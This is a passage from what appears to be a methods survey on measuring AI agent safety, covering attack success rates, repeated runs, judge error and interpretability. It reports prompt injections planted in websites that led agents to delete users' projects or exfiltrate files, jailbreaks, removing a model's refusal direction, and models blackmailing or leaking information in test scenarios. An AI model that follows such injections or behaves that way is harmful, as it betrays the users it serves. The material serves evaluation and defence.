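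This method needs a diagram of which variables influence which others, because the same data can support different attributions under different diagrams. Testers of an AI agent can often avoid this problem by setting the conditions themselves, but only if they can switch each cause on and off separately. If a dishonest customer writes in Zulu because the agent is weak in it, the language is part of the attack. Treating the two as separate causes would then attribute to the language an effect of the attacker's choice.

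Averaging also hides how much the causes depend on each other. Consider a second agent with violation rates of 2% with neither cause, 19% with unfamiliar input, 23% with an attack and 40% with both. Its Shapley values are again 17 points for unfamiliar input and 21 for attacks, but here the effects of the two causes add up. Making the input familiar would cut its rate under attack from 40% to 23%, a drop of 17 points that matches the Shapley value. The same change would cut the first agent's rate from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 points. Stopping the attacks instead would cut the first agent's rate by 34 points. These two drops total 64 points, far more than the 38 points the two causes add together, because most of the first agent's violations need both causes and removing either one prevents them.

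In the first agent, the two causes acting separately account for 4 + 8 = 12 of the 38 points. The other 26 appear only when the causes combine, and the Shapley calculation splits them equally. The gap between the two shares (21 − 17 = 4) therefore equals the gap between the two rates measured separately (10 − 6 = 4). The 40% condition has by far the most violations, but it doesn't affect which cause ranks higher. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on that four-point gap would be about seven or eight points, so testers could not tell which cause contributed more. They could still be confident that the causes interact.

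One cause can also weaken the effect of another. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment by Deng and colleagues, switching to languages that are scarce on the web raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 15% without a jailbreak but lowered it from 82% to 79% with one. The Shapley values are 71 points for the jailbreak and four for the scarce languages. The four-point value averages an 11-point rise without the jailbreak and a three-point fall with it, so it doesn't describe the effect in either case. The jailbreak already produced unsafe answers so often in common languages that switching to scarce ones could add few more.

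Even the size of an interaction depends on whether the separate effects are assumed to add or multiply. In the example where the combined violation rate is 40%, unfamiliar input alone triples the rate from 2% to 6%, and an attack alone multiplies it by five, to 10%. The combined rate would be 14% if the effects added and 30%, fairly close to 40%, if they multiplied. Readers can't make either comparison from the two Shapley values alone, so testers should also publish all four violation rates.

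## Do safety scores measure resistance or general ability?

An attack can fail because the agent resisted it, or because the agent went along with it but failed to carry out the task. Most attack success rates count both as safe, so a weak model can look secure. A strong model can also look secure if the test mostly measures knowledge and reasoning that improve anyway as models get better.

### Security by incompetence

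*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) scored whether web agents fell for an attack separately from whether they carried it out. The agents did simple tasks, such as commenting on a post, on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. In 84 test cases, an attacker who could only post text on these sites planted instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting the user's project or changing the user's email address. A language model read each run and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the website to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

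Depending on the model and set-up, the attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The paper's abstract calls this "security by incompetence". Many agents started the attacker's task but then clicked on something irrelevant. The table shows four of the set-ups.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed under attack |
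|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, warned about injections | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web text low priority | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warned about injections | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenAI o1, trained to give web text low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both get a perfect safety score if only completed attacks count. But GPT-4o mostly ignored the injected instructions and did the user's task, while GPT-4o-mini followed them more than half the time and could rarely finish even the user's simple task.

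Better agents could lose this protection without becoming easier to fool. Attacks diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 about half the time, but it completed only about 7% of the attacks that diverted it, so its attack success rate was 3.6%. If it learned to use websites well enough to complete 90% of those attacks, that rate would rise to 45%, even if attacks diverted it no more often. The results for another agent are consistent with this. o1 did best of the tested agents on a separate set of ordinary web tasks, and it completed about 19% of the attacks that diverted it.

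Some unfinished attacks do reflect resistance, though. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it sometimes started the attacker's task and then returned to the user's.

### Newer agents

WASP's injections still divert later models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts every diversion as a successful attack. For agents without extra defences, it reports attack success rates of 36% to 61% on the Reddit copy and 15% to 29% on the GitLab copy. However, *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises WASP's fixed attacks as too weak to test newer models.

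*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence of what happens as agents improve. It tested agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, with instructions planted in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. Like WASP, it recorded attempts as well as successes. GPT-4o attempted 92% of the attacks and completed 66%. When the attack was to steal the user's files through the forum, GPT-4o tried 88% of the time but never succeeded.

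The researchers also ran 50 of the tasks from the beginning, so each agent had to find the page with the injection on its own, and they examined by hand why attacks failed. In the table below, "lacked the ability" covers runs in which the agent either never reached that page or tried to carry out the attack but could not finish.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Lacked the ability | Ignored the injection | Detected the injection |
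|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate for almost opposite reasons. Sonnet 3.7 mostly lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted, whereas Opus 4.6 recognised the injection every time an attack failed. Opus 4.5, which came between them, had the skill to carry out the attacks but seldom noticed them, and its attack success rate was 83%.

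Testers can remove part of the ability problem by starting the agent on the page that contains the injection. On these 50 tasks, Sonnet 3.7's attack success rate was 100% when it started there and 50% in full runs. The 100% figure is inflated because Liao and colleagues chose the tasks on which attacks worked best from that starting point, but the drop is still consistent with the 15 runs in which the agent never found the page.

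The same pattern appears in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, a November 2026 test of agents that control physical equipment. The attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra was 72% at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation at any setting, so the lower rates can't be due to refusals. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 35 runs per setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

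Low attack success rates can also have causes other than resistance. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a cost limit had cut its runs short. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make agents use their owners' computing power, accounts and other resources on an attacker's behalf. About 90% of the attacks on GPT-5.5 worked. The agent blocked only about half of the failed attacks for safety reasons. In most of the others, it never used the resource.

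One remedy is to give the agent a harmless task that takes the same steps as the attack. If the attack tries to make the agent change the user's email address, the tester can have the user request that change. If the agent can't make the change for the user, its failure to make it for the attacker isn't evidence of resistance. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) compares attack success with performance on ordinary tasks more broadly. Of 44 attacks on web software, 38 to 40 still worked when passed through an AI agent, depending on which of three agents was used. The agent that let the fewest attacks through also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, and none of the attacks it stopped failed because of a selective refusal. However, a difference of two attacks is too small to rank the agents.

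### Wrong answers after a jailbreak

Chatbots can also fail in a way that looks like safety. A jailbreak may get past a model's refusal training but degrade the model's output so much that the answer is useless. If testers count only useful harmful answers as successful attacks, they may wrongly conclude that the guardrail held.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers, because judging whether a dangerous answer is correct takes expertise. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. They also reworded maths problems to mention dangerous objects, which triggered a model's existing safety training. Since odd wording might cause mistakes, they made a second version about harmless things like unicorns and kept only the problems that the model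 could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys, counting only the questions it no longer refuses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but only 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that got past refusals just as well cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The guardrail failed in all these cases, even when the answers were wrong.

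Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks used codes, and larger models could decode some that Haiku couldn't. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when arguing that it is safe to release.

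These two studies suggest recording refusal and answer quality separately. This would also remove the ambiguity in Ifebi and colleagues' language tests, which counted every response except a refusal as a successful attack.

### Safety tests that track general ability

A strong model may get a high safety score simply because the test is hard. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in ability as progress in safety.

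They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put each test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. If B is the table of scaled scores, with one row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

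This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores. The last step was to calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety test. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models scored as safer.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
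|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. By contrast, more capable models did worse on sycophancy, pandering more.

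Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track ability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. Even within one bias test, BBQ, the correlation between scores and capability was −0.37 for questions with too little information to answer and 0.77 for questions with enough.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general ability. If violations come mainly from misreading a rule, any good test of them should show this correlation. But the correlation makes a better score weak evidence of better safety training. It also doesn't prove that ability caused the improvement, since developers may put more safety training into their most capable models.

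### An audit of four agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to four agent safety tests, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The AgentDojo analysis covered only five models, too few for firm conclusions.

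R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Giving the same answer for every record scores higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of correct answers on safe records and on unsafe records, so a constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

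The choice of score also changed how closely R-Judge results tracked general ability. When the same answers from 20 models were scored in three ways, the correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records labelled correctly.

Small samples also made the correlations unreliable. Among seven models, those that were better at passing safe records looked less safe on AgentHarm (correlation −0.64), which suggested a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model correlation is unstable too, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

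They also compared general ability, measured by MMLU and a science test, with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. More capable models completed more of τ²-bench's shop tasks (correlation 0.60), but they seemed less safe in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation with safety was −0.44 for 21 models (95% interval −0.85 to 0.09). With 40 models it weakened to −0.16 (interval −0.54 to 0.22), so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a weak positive one. Models of similar ability also behaved very differently. On a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

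AgentHarm may make weak models look safe, because it gives a low harm score both to an agent that refuses and to one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but it resisted only 32% of the InjecAgent attacks to which it gave a valid response. The similarly weak Mistral-Nemo scored 0.35 on AgentHarm, so weakness doesn't guarantee a good score. To find out why Llama scored so high, testers would need to count its refusals and failed attempts separately.

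### When the output is unusable

Weak models also produce more output that testers can't score, such as a tool call in the wrong format. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for o3-mini, and it tended to be higher for more capable models. The benchmark's usual score excludes invalid outputs, so it generally discards more evidence about weaker models.

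Nobody knows what the model would have done in those cases, but testers can calculate the two extremes. Counting every invalid output as safe gives the lowest possible violation rate, and counting every one as a violation gives the highest:

lowest rate = violations / all cases

highest rate = (violations + invalid outputs) / all cases

Llama-3.1-8B gave valid outputs in 116 of 300 cases, and the attack succeeded in 79 of those 116, or 68%. If the other 184 cases all count as failed attacks, the success rate over all cases is 79/300, or 26%, the lowest possible. If they all count as successes, it is (79 + 184)/300, or 88%, the highest possible. The table gives the same calculation for other models, based on the audit's figures.

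| Model | Valid outputs | Attack success among valid outputs | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 68.1% | 26.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 of 300 | 40.2% | 26.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 of 300 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 274 of 300 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The width of each range equals the share of invalid outputs. Among valid outputs, GPT-4.1-nano looks about twice as resistant as o3-mini, but its range includes o3-mini's rate, so either could be more resistant. DeepSeek-R1 did better than o3-mini on these 300 cases however its invalid outputs are counted. Accounting for sampling error would widen the ranges.

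An invalid output may be harmless in use if the software around the model discards it, so the lowest rate can fairly describe a particular system. It describes the model poorly, because an operator might later add software that repairs badly formatted tool calls.

### Three scores for the airline's agent

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) proposes replacing the single safety score with three. Competence means the action accomplishes what the user wants. Restraint means it uses no more authority than the agent was given. Resistance means it doesn't follow a malicious request or an instruction planted by an attacker. An action counts as fully safe only if it meets all three.

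A score based only on whether the agent refused would mix up competence and resistance, because an agent that refuses everything resists every attack. In an extreme example from *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before they had read any outside text, compared with 3% for the same kind of model without this training. A refusal score would also miss failures of restraint, in which the agent does more than it was asked to do. For example, a customer might ask the airline's agent to cancel her own ticket, and it might cancel the tickets of everyone on the booking. A refusal score would miss this error because nobody attacked the agent and it had no reason to refuse.

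Li and Zhao define authority as what the user has granted. For the airline, authority must also depend on its policy, since a customer can't give the agent permission to break the airline's rules. The airline could then measure competence with honest customers whose tickets qualify for cancellation, restraint with honest customers whose tickets don't, and resistance with customers who lie. It should record attempted cancellations as well as completed ones.

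| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted cancellations completed | 20% | 98% |
| Forbidden cancellations attempted for honest customers | 30% | 5% |
| Forbidden cancellations attempted for liars | 50% | 10% |
| Forbidden cancellations completed for liars | 10% | 10% |

Both agents have an attack success rate of 10%. But agent A believes half of the liars and usually fails to operate the booking system. If the airline gave it a simpler booking tool, its attack success rate could rise to nearly 50%. The same tool would barely change agent B's rate.

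The three scores show where a failure occurs but not why, so the airline would still need separate checks for capability failure, distribution shift and goal conflict. Restraint is also hard to score when the policy has more than one reasonable reading.

Li and Zhao go further and argue that software outside the model must enforce restraint, because the text a model reads doesn't contain the limits of the model's authority. That premise fits an agent told vaguely to tidy someone's inbox better than it fits the airline's agent, whose instructions include the cancellation rules.

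## What do repeated runs of the same case reveal?

Language models generate text partly at random, so testers who run each case only once can't tell an occasional failure from one that happens every time.

Suppose two models each break a rule in 10% of single runs. Model A always fails on the same tenth of the cases and never on the others, while Model B has a 10% chance of failing on each run of any case. If testers run each case 30 times, A will break the rule at least once in 10% of the cases, and B in about 96%.

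The two models need different fixes. Taking a majority vote of three runs before acting would cut B's violation rate to 2.8% but leave A's at 10%. An attacker can repeat almost any request to B until it works. To attack A, they have to find one of the cases where it fails, but can then use that case every time.

Even two runs per case would distinguish these models. In a set of 100 cases, A would fail both times on ten and pass both times on the rest. B would fail both times on about one case and once on about 18. Most real models fall somewhere between A and B, and testers need more runs to estimate how often a model fails on a particular case.

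*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into variance between questions and variance between runs of the same question. Both models have a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but all of it is between cases for A and between runs for B. With 100 cases run once, each score has a standard error of three percentage points. Running each case 30 times reduces B's standard error to about half a point. A's stays at three, because only new cases can show whether the first 100 included unusually many cases that A fails. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the variance between runs was usually larger than the variance between questions, so repeated runs can make such comparisons much more precise.

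### The chance of at least one violation

If a case has a violation probability of p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one violation in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Testers don't know p, so they run the case n times and count the violations, c. They then calculate how often a random selection of k of those runs would include at least one violation. This measure is called pass@k because it comes from tests in which success was the thing to count:

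pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one violation in four runs, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 50% and pass@3 is 75%.

Nakash and colleagues used this formula for their airline customers. The last column below shows the result three tries would give if every task had the same risk, as in model B.

| Customer | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Three tries, equal risk |
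|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 42.5% | 53.3% | 57.5% | 81% |
| Plan based on the policy | 70.0% | 79.2% | 83.8% | 97% |

The agent's violation rates rose much less than they would have if every task carried equal risk. The agent evidently failed repeatedly on some tasks and did not fail on others, which is closer to model A. The strategic customer's excess stayed between 26 and 28 points.

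In other situations, the excess can depend heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time on every case and an attack succeeds 5% of the time. The excess is four percentage points after one try and about 52.5 after 30. After 300 tries it falls to about five, because the plain request has by then succeeded at least once in 95% of cases. To compare attack methods, testers should give both sides the same number of tries. To estimate real losses, they should use the number of tries each kind of customer is likely to make.

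We can reasonably assume that tries are independent when each one starts with a new conversation and the same data. That assumption fails if the agent remembers the customer, if the airline blocks people after several refusals, or if an attacker learns from each refusal.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their estimated chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total, averaged 86%.

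| Model | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles model A. Extra tries hardly change its score, so it mostly misses the same few questions. If its errors were spread evenly over the questions, it would get all four tries right only about 91% of the time and at least one right almost always. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with a gap of 31 points between the two middle columns. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model missed on all six runs, and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

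A failure that recurs across runs can also be very narrow. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants together drew 11. Running those three many more times would have revealed little about the fourth, so repeated runs can't replace varied cases.

These scores don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Most of the failures are wrong answers rather than broken rules, but false refusals accumulate in the same way. All the questions were harmless, yet Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score for 16 right answers by 4.4 points.

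### Refusals that hold most of the time

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in the usual way, with 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 tries.

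With so many tries, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests will get at least one false flag in 10,000 tries. The judge in this experiment must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, because it flagged something for only 17.9% of the requests. It might still have made more mistakes with another model, so people should check a sample of the rare answers it flags.

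Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore altered each model to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight equal to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt at an attack, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the probability for another.

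Erratic refusals can also mean that the rule is unclear. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refused, partly answered or answered). For 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. The models had probably learned a clear rule about self-harm, but it is often debatable whether quoting a text is forbidden.

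Even with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of requests received different verdicts across runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. A low temperature also does not make an unsafe model safe. If one answer in ten is a violation, lowering the temperature may only keep testers from seeing it.

### Accidents and systematic faults

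It is tempting to treat erratic failures as accidents and dependable ones as signs of a deeper fault. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a version of this idea to ask whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They start from a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance's share of the error:

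incoherence = variance / error

For the two models, we can count a violation as 1 and correct behaviour as 0. For a case with violation probability p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Model A's incoherence is zero because its failures never vary. Model B's is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, generally with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and safety questions about topics such as the model being disconnected. The main measure for multiple-choice questions defined error differently, but squared error gave similar results.

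In all these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate. Programming runs showed the same pattern when compared by number of actions.

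Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, much as a majority vote helps model B but not model A.

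Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the tasks they measured, but variance is a poor guide to cause when a failure is rare. If a case fails with probability p, variance makes up a share of 1 − p of the squared error. A fault that appears in 5% of runs therefore counts as 95% variance, whatever produces it. Suppose the airline's agent gives in to upset customers 5% of the time because it puts too much weight on satisfying them. This goal conflict is a systematic cause, but the failure would count as almost entirely random under the formula. Comparing violation rates for calm and upset customers would still reveal the cause.

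A similar problem arises with open-ended safety questions, for which the researchers measured how much the wording of the answers varied. A model that pursued the same forbidden aim in a different way each time would look incoherent on this measure.

Bias doesn't identify the cause of a failure either. An agent that misreads the cancellation rule the same way every time shows bias and no variance, but the cause is a capability failure rather than a wrong goal. Reliable failure in an unfamiliar language would look the same. Measuring bias also requires a correct answer to compare against, which an ambiguous policy does not provide.

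A badly specified training goal would also appear as bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of error could dominate as more capable models reduce other errors. They believe their tasks were largely free of it, so their experiments provide little evidence about how common it will be.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then receive billions. If each of n requests has its own violation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one violation is

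1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one violation across many requests can be high even when each request carries little risk. A million independent requests, each with a one-in-a-million risk, have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the highest risks in a large deployment from a small test. They first estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the model never shows it in an ordinary run. They convert this into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores,

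ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where S = 1/n, which gives the score expected for the riskiest of n requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has a violation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The line implies that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, in this case a third, from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 and −1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a violation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

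Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

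The method assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of those in deployment and that attackers do not adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on toxic messages from real users, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They identify two ways this can happen. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of request that the deployment contains. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about these rare ones. For a guardrail, this is another case of distribution shift, which more runs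 of the same test prompts would not reveal.

### When can success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately. They describe a published comparison that failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second was scored on a single answer. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

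They recommend comparing any attack that uses many tries with plain repetition. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an older model, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study scored below 60%. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which probably raised both figures.

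Judges can break the second condition. If a judge catches a share t of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, then

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Kaur (2026) makes the broader point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate describes the whole test, not just the model.

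Comparing two attacks fairly means giving them the same number of tries, but which one succeeds more often can depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was less successful on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Randomly varying a prompt can also produce a jailbreak given enough tries, so a low success rate on the first try is weak evidence that a guardrail will hold.

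How fast the success rate grows with repeated tries depends on how risk is spread across requests. Feng and colleagues model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. The share of requests that resist all N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the requests that resist all N tries would also resist ten times as many. The resistant share would fall much faster in model B, where every request carries the same risk, and would not fall at all in model A. Using 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Like the basic formula, it assumes that the tries on each request are independent.

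Researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison because most studies publish only the final percentage. If testers published the number of runs and violations for every case, anyone could use the pass@k formula to calculate the success rate for fewer tries and compare two studies at the same number of tries.

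## What can internal states, transcripts and incident records show?

A violation rate is measured over many runs, but a real incident usually happens only once. Investigators have to work from what it left behind, usually a transcript and some of the software's records. If they can run the model themselves, they can also examine its internal states.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a particular idea, such as harmfulness. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

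direction = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts), scaled to length 1

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a new prompt, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2. A prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, slightly closer to the harmless average.

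The result depends on where in the text researchers take the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from just after the user's request, when the model is about to reply. Removing the direction found there made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from the last token of the request itself and identifies a different direction, which tracks whether the model recognises the request as harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on both findings.

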